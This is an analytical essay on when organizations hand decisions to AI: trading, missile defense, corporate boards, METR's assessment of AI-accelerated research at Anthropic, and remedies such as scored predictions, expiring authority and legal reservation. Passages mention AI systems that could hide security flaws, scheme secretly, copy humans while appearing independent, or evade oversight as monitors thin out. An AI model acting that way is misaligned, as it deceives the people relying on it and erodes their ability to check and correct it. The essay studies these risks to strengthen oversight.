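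Progress at Anthropic has already sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating the company with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the increase to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. When METR included other companies' models in the trend, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Globaia.

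Faster AI progress leaves less time for decisions that nobody used to consider urgent. AI now advances about as much during a three-month safety review as it did during a six-month review two years ago. Anthropic probably finished training two more models while METR was investigating, so an evaluator who needed three months for each model would never catch up.

So far, people seem to keep the decisions where judgment matters most. In Epoch AI's own rough ratings, which Globaia summarizes, AI typically leads in writing code, launching training runs and reviewing code at the leading companies. People still decide what to work on, how to divide up computing power and what to release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in one test in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later. But reproducing a result doesn't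 require choosing which question is worth asking.

### Is the loop already feeding itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results could speed it up further. The time available for human decisions would keep shrinking if this loop sustained itself, but would shrink once and then stay roughly the same if AI only gave research a one-time boost.

METR attributes the faster progress mainly to AI helping human researchers, and says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, so its findings don't show a self-sustaining loop. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress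 only doubled. They may have overestimated their gains, or other steps, such as review and long experiments, may have held them back.

METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", while the company says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The threshold requires progress at about twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. A one-time boost could also meet it, and Globaia notes that METR's data fit either explanation.

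Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Competitive pressure therefore makes it harder for outsiders to judge how fast the window is closing.

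More reviewers would help AI companies with code, and probably with the most serious transcripts, but it is harder for one company to give itself more time. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single laboratory would only change who leads, and it has called for a way to slow or pause development that several countries could verify. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

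A limit that applied to every company would give people back some of the time they have lost to competition. It could also reduce the amount of work to review if it capped the number of agents each company could run. But it wouldn't give research directors a reason to keep choosing the projects if they came to believe that an AI chose better ones.

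## Which pressure is harder to hold back with a cautious order of delegation?

Under a cautious order of delegation, people keep a decision until they have evidence that an AI can be trusted with it. When they are under pressure to decide faster, they lose a lot by waiting for that evidence. People who want to delegate because they already believe the AI decides better see little reason to test it.

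### The price of holding back

A trading firm that delegates cautiously loses money the same day. Suppose it earns £10,000 a day from races and then has a person check every order before it goes out. By the close of trading, its rivals have taken nearly all of that income, and its accounts show the size of the loss. If it is a market maker, faster firms also pick off its outdated quotes, as Aldridge notes.

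Directors who hold back lose much less, and they may never notice the loss. In the earlier merger example, the AI chose well 70 percent of the time alone and 66 percent of the time with a reviewer. A board that makes four major decisions a year and keeps reviewing them would make one extra bad decision about every six years, which nobody could tell apart from ordinary bad luck.

Directors can also compromise in ways that a trading firm can't. A board can cut its review from three months to one and still have a real review, or it could review only the deals worth more than $100 million. Cutting a trading firm's human check to a single glance wouldn't help, because a person's reaction time is at least 20,000 times as long as the winning margin that Aquilina and colleagues found in the typical London race.

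The need for speed has led militaries to depart from the cautious order before. Missile interception belongs near the end of that order, but by the 1980s warships carried guns that could fire at missiles automatically. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft, which showed how much crews still had to learn about such systems.

### Where the pressure stops

Pressure from speed applies only to decisions that must be made quickly, and people can usually measure how much time they have. A navy can time a missile, and a security team can look up how fast intruders spread through a network. Better AI doesn't make the missile arrive sooner, though rivals who use AI can shorten the time available for decisions that used to be slow.

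The pressure from better judgment has no such limit, because an AI might be better at any decision. Suppose a company makes 100 kinds of decision, and the AI's accuracy ranges evenly from 30 percent on the hardest kind to 80 percent on the easiest. If human review stops helping once the AI is right more than 73 percent of the time, as in the earlier estimate from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the company would get better decisions by delegating 14 of those kinds. A new model that is 10 points more accurate at everything would raise the number to 34, and another 10 points would raise it to 54.

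Better judgment is also worth most on the decisions that the cautious order delegates last. If an AI raises the chance of a good result by 4 percentage points, it adds $4 to the expected value of a $100 decision and $40 million to that of a $1 billion one. The high stakes that give a cautious person reason to wait also make directors want to use the AI.

The cautious order can even add to this pressure. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) describes how people come to trust an AI on simple, safe, repetitive tasks and then ask it to take on increasingly sophisticated ones. Each success on an easy task makes the next handover feel more reasonable, but an AI that has sorted 10,000 invoices correctly has given little evidence that it can rescue a failing bank. The paper points out that governments have ended many financial crises with creative new solutions,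 and that an AI may recommend something confidently even when it knows little about the likely outcome. An automated ship's gun that works well creates similar pressure to automate slower decisions only through the same kind of trust.

Errors could slow delegation. Tomašev and colleagues note that people's trust in automation can be fragile and that they quickly withdraw it after an unexpected failure. This check works well when the failure is obvious, as it was when CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers, but badly for acquisitions, because a bad one may take years to show.

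### What each kind of delegation leaves on record

An organization usually knows when it has delegated a fast decision, because somebody has to switch on the automatic weapon or connect the trading program to an exchange. It can often also reconstruct what the machine did. An exchange, for example, keeps a record of every order.

Outsiders may see much less, because public data can leave out failed attempts. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) notes this about CME, an American futures exchange. But the exchange and its regulator still know that machines are making these decisions.

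Directors can delegate a slow decision without switching on any system. In the earlier example of a board that approved 49 of 50 proposals, the minutes could be identical whether the directors were careful or careless. Careless directors have delegated their decisions, though they never voted to do so and might sincerely deny it.

*HAIF*, the framework for teams of people and AI agents, is meant to prevent this. It counts any delegation that a team hasn't written down as a violation, and has teams measure how often reviewers accept work that turns out to be wrong. That measure would separate careful directors from careless ones only once somebody knew which approved proposals were mistakes.

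A cautious order depends on somebody noticing each step and deciding whether to take it. If the directors gradually read less and nobody notices, they never get a chance to refuse. Speed pushes people to take a step they can see, but an AI's better judgment, or a belief in it, can lead them to take one without noticing.

### How long an AI takes to earn trust

Suppose an organization will delegate a decision only after the AI has built up a clean record. If the AI fails with probability *p* each time, and each result is independent of the others, its chance of getting through *n* decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is the solution to

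(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

which is close to *p* = 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. After 30 decisions without a failure, the organization can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. After 3,000, it can be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

Doctors use the same rule for side effects that nobody has seen yet. The Canadian statistician Hanley set it out in the 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a later article in a medical journal, says every practicing surgeon should know it.

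In the London data, the average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day. That is about 105 races a minute across all hundred shares during the exchange's eight-and-a-half-hour trading day.

| Decision | How often it comes up | Time for 30 | Time for 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races in FTSE 100 shares | 53,700 a day | 17 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Loans at a bank (invented) | 200 a day | Under 2 hours | 15 working days |
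| Patriot against ballistic missiles | 9 in the 2003 war | More than 3 such wars | More than 300 such wars |
| Major decisions by a board | 4 a year | 7.5 years | 750 years |

These times cover only making the decisions. The bank has to wait a year or more to see who repays. A board might wait three years to see how an acquisition turned out, so it would need more than ten years to finish judging its 30 decisions.

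If its AI supplier replaces the model every year, a board that decides four times a year never sees more than four decisions by any one model. A trading firm that installs a new program in the morning can have 3,000 results from it by lunch.

Even 30 decisions without a disastrous choice isn't very reassuring. If the AI makes such a choice 5 percent of the time, about 21 in every 100 boards would still get through 30 decisions without seeing one, and those boards would be the most inclined to delegate. After one failure, the limit is about 4.7/*n*, so a board would need about 47 decisions in total, or nearly 12 years, to get back to 10 percent.

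The rule works only for failures that should almost never happen. Some winners of London races lose money, and Aquilina and colleagues quote the head of Virtu, a large trading firm, as saying that only 51 or 52 percent of its trades are profitable. A trading firm that counted every loss would never get a clean record, so it has to count something rarer, such as a program flooding the exchange with wrong orders. Likewise, an AI that picks good acquisitions 70 percent of the time has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of picking 30 good ones in a row. A board can use the rule to look for deals that would bankrupt the company, but to learn whether the AI is better than the directors on ordinary deals, it needs the much longer comparison described earlier, with about 350 decisions by each.

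Somebody also has to look for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends that before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero, reviewers ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. A board that never re-examines old deals will record no failures, however the AI performs.

Boards could get around the shortage by pooling their records. If 750 companies each made four major decisions a year with the same AI, they would have 3,000 decisions after one year. Pooling is probably the best hope for earning trust in strategy, but the companies would be using the same model in the same economy. An AI that underestimated the risk of a recession would get hundreds of deals wrong at once, after years of getting none wrong. Danielsson, an economist who studies financial crises, expects most financial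 institutions to end up running the same few models (Danielsson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides).

### Calm days and rare events

The 3/*n* rule assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, and that often isn't true. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that may make several mistakes in a row when it meets sudden bad weather. It also mentions software that corrupts its own memory when it fails, which makes it more likely to fail again.

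In trading, the equivalent of bad weather is a crash. Suppose a program never fails on a normal day but mishandles 1 percent of races on a crash day, and one trading day in 250 is a crash day. A firm tests it in all FTSE 100 shares for 20 days. There is a 92 percent chance that the test includes no crash day, and the program then completes more than a million races without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the firm would conclude that it fails in fewer than 3 races in a million. Its true average is 40 in a million, and all of those failures happen on crash days, with more than 500 on each.

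The firm ran a million races, but over only 20 days, and the number of days limits what it can learn about bad days. Twenty clean days show only that bad days probably come less often than about one in seven. The firm would need about 750 clean days, or three years of trading, to be confident that they come less often than one in 250. So half an hour, in which the firm collects 3,000 races, is long enough to find a bug that appears at random, but not a weakness that appears only in a crash.

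According to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". They also found that a system with no failures should sometimes inspire less confidence than one with a few. A long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable, or that it succeeds only while conditions stay the same. A few isolated failures, each followed by a return to normal, are some evidence against the second explanation.

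Financial crises are rarer than crash days. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, puts them at about one year in 43, so there is little data on the events that matter most. A regulator that wanted to see an AI handle 30 crises would have to wait about 1,300 years. Danielsson calls this "wrong-way risk", because people come to trust AI in ordinary conditions, though it has learned very little about extreme ones. AI may also change crises themselves. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that it could either stabilize the financial system or make it riskier, and that future crises will probably be more intense because AI responds to shocks so quickly.

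Missile defense gains even less from a clean record, because its decisions are fast but rare. If Patriots had handled all nine ballistic missiles perfectly in 2003, the Army could have been 95 percent confident only that they would fail less than about 28 percent of the time. (This uses the exact formula, since 3/*n* is less accurate with so few trials.) Tests can add to the nine, but an enemy will try to attack in ways the tests didn't cover.

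A defense system can miss a real missile or mistake a friendly plane for one, though, and the second mistake is easier to test for because planes fly past much more often than missiles do. An army could leave the software running in peacetime with the launchers disconnected and record every airliner it would have shot at. If 1,000 planes a day fly past the radar, the software would face 3,000 trials in three days. Wartime flights are harder to classify, since planes fly low and their identification signals fail, but this test would at least catch a system that can't handle ordinary traffic.

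Strategic decisions are both rare and varied. Gans shows that when an AI's tasks differ in many ways, people are slow to learn which ones it does reliably. If acquisitions differed in industry, country, size and economic conditions, with three possibilities for each, there would be 81 kinds of deal. A board that made four deals a year would need at least 20 years to see each kind once.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

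Some AI forecasters expect powerful people to delegate in the wrong order, handing over trust to AI too early and decisions too late, though they aren't confident in this prediction. People hand over a decision when the AI makes it, even if a person formally approves it. They hand over trust when the AI could seriously harm them if it tried, so they rely on it not to. The forecasters expect leaders to hand over trust while the risk is still high, and to keep a person in the loop on decisions long after that person mostly gets in the way.

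A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program is trusting it not to hide a security flaw. Each change may be small, easy to test and easy to reverse, so a cautious order of delegation would allow it early. Only the changes together put the AI in a position to do great harm. Cautious sequencing can miss this because it ranks decisions one at a time. Similarly, a company could safely isolate one laptop automatically but not 5,000.

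The first half of the prediction therefore seems plausible, especially in AI companies. People see very few transcripts of Anthropic's agents, so the company already relies heavily on automated monitors. Very few people would be able to notice if it trusted its agents too early, though this doesn't show that it does.

The evidence that people hold on to decisions too long is mixed. In the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors collected, people who had the final say made results worse on tasks where the AI was stronger, which fits that claim. But nobody has shown that AI is stronger at decisions about mergers or public policy. If board approval has already become nominal, the forecasters may also have the timing backward, because decisions that seem to stay with people too long could already have passed to the AI.

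Even a trustworthy AI might be the wrong decision-maker. The forecasters compare it to a candidate for chief executive of a nonprofit who would never lie to the board or refuse to leave, but who wants to take the organization in a direction the board doesn't want. So they think it might make sense for people to keep making decisions for a while even after they come to trust the AI.

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, is more willing to let an AI's values differ from people's. He mainly argues about whether, not when, people should hand over high-stakes decisions. He would first want strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming, that their preferences are stable, and that they are good at philosophy and open to changing their minds. These conditions would postpone the handover of trust, which the forecasters expect to come too early. But he worries that short-term measures against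 handing over decisions would lower the odds that people ever hand them over.

Adelstein thinks people should keep a veto only for a limited time. He thinks human vetoes wouldn't improve the decisions of a much wiser AI, just as an amateur's veto wouldn't improve the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The comparison works only once we know which player is better. An amateur could lose 30 games to Carlsen in a weekend, but a board needs 7.5 years to make 30 decisions and longer to learn how they turned out. A veto can also be worth keeping to prevent a rare disaster, as in the earlier merger example, even if it makes the average decision slightly worse.

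He has a better argument about how the handover might happen. He expects selection pressures to favor turning over critical decisions to AI, and he compares the process to future generations taking over from the present one, which nobody decides on. Something close to this happens on the board whose members gradually stop reading. But he also thinks a gradual handover would include some clear choices, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system, and that people who hand over early should ideally keep a legal process for taking control back. A cautious order has a better chance of holding when those choices come up, because somebody has to propose the change openly.

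Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because he thinks more capable ones are harder to check and more likely to scheme. Directors who delegate to get better judgment would naturally choose the most capable AI they can buy, which, if Greenblatt is right, is the one they should trust least.

### How the answer depends on time and frequency

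Over the next few years, speed is the harder pressure to hold back for the decisions it affects. A trading firm that waits loses money today, and a ship that waits may be hit. Pressure to delegate slow decisions is easier to resist for now, because a board loses little by continuing to review its acquisitions.

Giving in to the pressure for speed does less damage when decisions are frequent. In trading, a firm can start a new program with small orders and collect thousands of results in a day, so it can still apply the cautious order to the program's work even though people no longer make the trades. The firm has to set separate limits for crash days, which the results don't cover. In missile defense, the cautious order mostly fails. A navy can't wait for evidence, and waiting would produce very little evidence about real attacks, so it has to rely mostly on limits that people write in advance.

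The cautious order works best for decisions that are slow and frequent, such as loans. A bank can keep its loan officers while it compares their choices with an AI's, and so test whether the AI judges better before delegating to it. If the pressure to delegate such decisions becomes irresistible, the reason may be that the AI is better at them.

Over ten or twenty years, the pressure from better judgment is likely to be harder to hold back than the pressure from speed, especially for slow and rare decisions. Each new model gives directors another reason to trust AI, but no single model builds a long enough record on major decisions to show whether they are right. Directors may then never delegate, or they may delegate on trust alone, which can happen without a vote. This forecast assumes that AI will come to seem better at strategy. That isn't certain, since several newer models did worse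 than older ones at running the simulated battery company.

Competition could lead companies to delegate decisions to AI sooner. Once rivals close deals within days, a cautious board will know which deals it lost by waiting but will still have no good way to check whether the AI chooses better deals. AI companies may reach this point first because they are already racing one another.

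## Which remedies fit pressure from better judgment?

Giving people more time is the obvious remedy for pressure from speed, but it does little for a reviewer who will defer to the AI anyway. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 images. The experts first worked without AI, then judged the images again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions they judged half of the images under time pressure.

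The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7 percent of cases a wrong estimate from the AI led an expert to drop a correct answer. The time limit made these mistakes larger but no more frequent, so more time probably wouldn't have prevented them.

Limits that people approve in advance, the warship captain's remedy, suit situations that repeat. The captain could describe a missile by its speed and height because most missiles of that kind behave alike. Park draws on an old argument in economics that people who delegate can't list every contingency beforehand, and that qualities such as prudence and fairness are hard to write into a contract. For example, a board might bar its AI from giving any division more than half of the year's investment. If a flood then wrecked one division's main factory, rebuilding it could take more than the limit allows.

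Remedies for pressure from better judgment can also fail against pressure from speed. Reading a 100-word explanation takes about 25 seconds, more than 300,000 times as long as the average race between traders on the London Stock Exchange. Even directors who have a month to decide may gain little from an explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A director can rarely check a ten-year forecast with less effort than it would take to make one.

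### A company with $200 million to invest

Suppose a company makes pumps and valves and has recently started selling sensors that detect leaks in water pipes. Each quarter its directors split $50 million of investment among the three businesses. A supplier offers an AI that would decide the split itself, and most of the directors believe it would do better than they do. This quarter it would give the sensor business $20 million.

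The directors have weeks to decide, so they could keep the AI as an adviser and vote on every disagreement. That protects the company only if they still judge the proposals themselves. Five remedies might help them do this or find out whether they need to.

### Writing down a view first

Each director could write down her own split, with reasons, before seeing the AI's. The form should accept "no view yet", because Marcoccia and colleagues found that people rarely admit doubt once they have seen the AI's answer.

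The form also lets the board measure how far the AI moves its members. If *I* is a director's initial figure, *A* is the AI's and *F* is her final one, the weight she gives the advice is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

If a director writes down $10 million for sensors, sees the AI's figure of $20 million and votes for $16 million, she has moved 60 percent of the way toward the AI's figure, which is a weight of 0.6. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way toward advice on average, and family doctors moved about 54 percent of the way toward an AI's estimates of cancer risk. A director whose weight is 1 every quarter has delegated her vote to the AI. That might be sensible if the AI's judgment is better than hers, but recording the weights would at least let the board know she is doing it.

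Some evidence suggests that this kind of design also improves judgment. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right three-quarters of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with a plain explanation followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people using one of three designs that made them think before accepting a suggestion. The experiment pooled the three designs, so it doesn't show the effect of answering first by itself.

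The benefit mostly disappeared over the whole test, where people found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with these designs and 56 percent with plain explanations. On the questions the AI got wrong, the designs raised accuracy from 8 to 27 percent, which should have added almost 5 points to the total. Accuracy must have fallen by roughly 5 points on the questions the AI got right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which people rely less on both bad and good advice.

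Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such designs made overreliance worse. The most effective designs also tend to frustrate people, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), so a busy board might soon drop them.

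The order in which people see the AI's answer and give their own may matter less than it seems. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85 percent and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent without AI. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points.

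The trial also found that the AI copied the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. The sensor company should therefore have the AI commit to its split before it sees what the directors wrote, because otherwise they could mistake copying for independent agreement.

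Committing to a view can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. The more confident they had been, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed, even after accounting for who was right. Someone who would switch half the time at one point on the five-point confidence scale would switch about 37 percent of the time one point higher. This was a small exploratory analysis. A director who has argued for a figure in front of colleagues probably finds it even harder to back down than someone solving puzzles alone.

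Writing down a view before consulting AI doesn't guarantee that it survives. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, describe an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that each made a private forecast for one month ahead, then either talked to colleagues or consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 and became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2 and became more accurate. The experiment covered only one share and one month, so the accuracy result could have reversed if the price had jumped. But the ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts down to the cent, a sign of overconfidence that doesn't depend on what the price did.

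### Attaching predictions that somebody can score

The board could require the AI to attach dated predictions with probabilities to each split, and have someone other than the supplier check them. For the sensor business, the AI might give an 80 percent chance that 30 water companies will have placed orders by June 30. It may take ten years to learn whether the sensors were a good investment, but the directors can count the orders in July.

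The Brier score, a common way to score such predictions, is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent prediction scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

If the AI attaches ten predictions to each quarterly split, the directors have 30 after nine months. Suppose it gave each one an 80 percent chance. If 24 come true, its average score is 0.16. If 18 come true, the score is 0.28, which is worse than saying 50 percent every time. An AI whose 80 percent predictions were right 80 percent of the time would do that badly only about once in 100 such sets. The board could therefore catch serious overconfidence within a year, while comparing the quality of whole decisions would take hundreds of decisions.

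The directors should give their own probabilities for the events the AI forecasts. If the AI scores better than they do, they have some evidence for trusting its judgment, and the pressure to delegate grows for a good reason.

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found the kind of error that a scored record would expose. Individual shares tend to reverse their recent moves, but language models forecast that trends would continue. The models were also too optimistic and gave ranges that were too narrow. An AI that had seen three good quarters of sensor sales might make the same mistake of expecting the trend to continue.

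Predictions have to be scored against what actually happened, since an AI and the experts who agree with it can both be wrong. Dated predictions with probabilities also keep doubts visible. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that important qualifications can drop out between forming a judgment and authorizing a decision. A phrase such as "strong growth potential" doesn't show the board how uncertain the original judgment was, but "80 percent likely by June 30" does.

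Once people know about a prediction, they can work toward it. The sensor division might offer ruinous discounts in June to reach the predicted 30 customers. A supplier that writes its own questions can choose easy ones, so the directors should write some of them. Thirty predictions about one company aren't independent, because a recession could make most of them fail together. And a good record on orders and costs doesn't show which goals the company should pursue. Still, this remedy tests the belief behind the pressure most directly, so a board that can adopt only one should probably choose it.

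### Having a second AI argue against the first

A second AI could argue for giving the sensor business only $5 million. It might point out that half of the expected orders depend on one city's budget, a fact the first AI mentioned in a footnote or left out. Park cites a theory by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole, in which advocates select the evidence that suits them but competition between opposing sides limits the damage.

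The second AI helps more the more it differs from the first. If each AI misses a fatal flaw 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If the second misses nine in ten of the flaws that the first misses, both miss it 18 percent of the time, so the board becomes more confident but catches few additional flaws. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, are probably closer to the second case. Using another supplier helps, and it may also bring in different values.

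Researchers have tested debates between AIs mostly on questions with known answers, and setting a capital budget has no known answer. In a related experiment, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted incomes, dating outcomes and whether offenders would commit new crimes, with advice from one, three or five AIs that didn't argue with each other. Having three advisers instead of one improved accuracy on two of the three tasks, from about 71 to 74 percent on incomes and from about 64 to 68 percent on dating. Five advisers were not clearly better than one. One participant explained, "If all three AIs disagreed, I changed my answer." That rule is sensible only if the three AIs didn't all make the same mistake.

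An AI that always objects to the first AI's proposals can do harm when the first AI is usually right. If it argues equally well against good and bad proposals, it will talk the directors out of many more good ones than bad ones. Its objections are most useful when they name a fact that somebody can check, such as the city's budget, because otherwise the directors are judging which AI writes better.

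### Letting the authority expire

The board could let the AI allocate $10 million a quarter until December 31, after which the directors would allocate all the money themselves unless they voted to renew. With an expiry date, directors who stop paying attention get the decision back instead of losing it without a vote. The AI's authority should also lapse whenever the supplier replaces the model, because the track record is from the old model.

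Requiring an annual vote on whether to keep delegating doesn't guarantee that anyone reconsiders the decision. The best comparison comes from mutual funds, where people delegate to other people. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, an American fund's contract with the firm that manages its money can't run past two years unless the fund's directors or shareholders approve it annually. In his letter to shareholders for 2002, the investor Warren Buffett complained that directors at thousands of funds had routinely rehired the same managers, however badly they had performed.

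The sensor company could make its directors less likely to renew the AI without scrutiny by requiring them to see its scores and having somebody prepare a plan for the next year without it. The company also has to keep people who can prepare the splits, because the directors can't realistically refuse to renew if the finance staff who used to do it have all left. Running one quarter a year without the AI would preserve the skill. If the AI's choices earn one percentage point more than the directors', that quarter has a small cost, about $500,000 on the company's $50 million.

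### Reserving the decision by law

A reserved decision is one that a law, charter or treaty requires a person to make. Company law already reserves some. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. An AI called SKAI has a seat on the board of Kazakhstan's wealth fund, which Delaware law wouldn't allow, but the directors of a Delaware company could still adopt everything an AI recommended.

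Delaware law gives directors a reason to be careful. It protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees, board committees and other persons whom the company chose with reasonable care for their expertise. An AI isn't a person, so directors who copied an AI's split without asking anybody else might not have that protection.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. This gives people the power to overrule the AI but doesn't ensure that they use it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, the Act also requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

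The rule hasn't started to apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Splitting a company's investment among its divisions isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't help the sensor company's directors even after those dates.

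Administrative law, which governs public agencies, offers a more detailed model. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, starts from the fact that the US Congress hands power to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from their purpose. Directors who delegate to a more capable AI would be in much the same position. Caputo is writing about AI systems that help govern AI, but most of the rules he describes would fit a company:

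- **A guiding principle.** Congress has to give an agency a principle to follow, and can't simply hand over power. The board might tell its AI to invest wherever it expects to earn more than 10 percent after tax.
- **Explicit permission for major questions.** An agency can't claim a very important power on the basis of vague wording. The AI couldn't close a division because closing it would raise returns.
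- **Reasons at the time.** Agencies must give the true reasons for their actions and can't invent better ones later. Courts check that the reasons and evidence hold together, even when they can't judge the technical answer.

Caputo also suggests letting an AI allocate a company's safety-testing budget, with a person approving very large shifts. The sensor company could do the same with capital, letting the AI move up to $5 million between divisions each quarter and putting anything larger to a vote. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' own readings of the laws that give them power. By analogy, someone other than the AI should decide whether a transfer falls within its limits.

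An AI's written reasons may not be what produced its recommendation, which weakens the comparison with officials. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually make AI easier to check than officials are, though he calls his analysis preliminary. Procedures also can't supply everything a real check needs. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno ask whether the person in the loop has the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest the machine. A law can guarantee time and perhaps information, but it has much less influence over whether a director cares enough to object.

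### What reserved decisions cost

If the AI is better, reserving decisions for people means accepting worse decisions. People don't usually insist on deciding for themselves when someone else is better at it. Herrmann and colleagues note that many of us let financial advisers invest our money, despite fees we would rather not pay, because their skill makes up for it. If the AI's splits earn one percentage point more a year than the directors', reserving the whole $200 million costs the company $2 million a year. Worse, the directors may respond by signing whatever the AI proposes, so that the AI in effect makes the decisions while the directors take the blame for them.

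The main reply is that reserving a decision lets people change course if the AI gets it wrong. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt expects people to defer to AIs on more and more decisions, but he still wants to preserve people's options and keep them in control of long-run choices that depend on values. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of the AI making an error that would cost the sensor company $300 million unless the directors stepped in. Being able to step in is then worth $3 million a year, more than the $2 million it costs. But if the directors' approval has become nominal and they would notice the problem only one time in five, it is worth only $600,000, which is less than it costs, so the objection holds.

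A company can keep the ability to take authority back from an AI without having people decide every split of its money. Its charter could reserve for directors the decisions that control the others, such as what the AI should aim for, how much money it may move and whether to renew its authority. These decisions come up perhaps once a year, so directors can give them real attention and leave the quarterly splits to the AI. The case for having people make the decision itself is stronger where nobody could undo it, as with a nuclear launch, or where whoever gained the power could refuse to give it back.

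### Matching remedies to pressures

Each remedy in the table works only under some conditions, and several that suit a board would be dangerous on a warship.

| Remedy | Pressure from speed | Pressure from better judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Longer window** | Works | Fails if reviewers defer anyway |
| **Batch auctions** | Work where rivals race to be first | Fail, because there is no race to stop |
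| **Bounded pre-authorization** | Works if people can describe the cases in advance | Works for simple caps on money, fails for cases nobody foresaw |
| **Staged rollout** | Works if a trial takes minutes or hours | Fails for one-off decisions such as mergers |
| **Clearer explanations** | Fail, because nobody has time to read them | Work if checking is easy, do harm if they make wrong advice convincing |
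| **Recording a view first** | Does harm by using up the window | Works in part, does harm if people then reject good advice |
| **Dated predictions** | Fail during an attack, work between attacks as a way to set limits | Work if somebody independent scores them, fail on questions of value |
| **A second AI that objects** | Fails if a person has to judge the argument | Unproven, does harm if it defeats good proposals |
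| **Expiring authority** | Works if people renew it in calm conditions, does harm if it lapses during an attack | Works unless renewal becomes routine |
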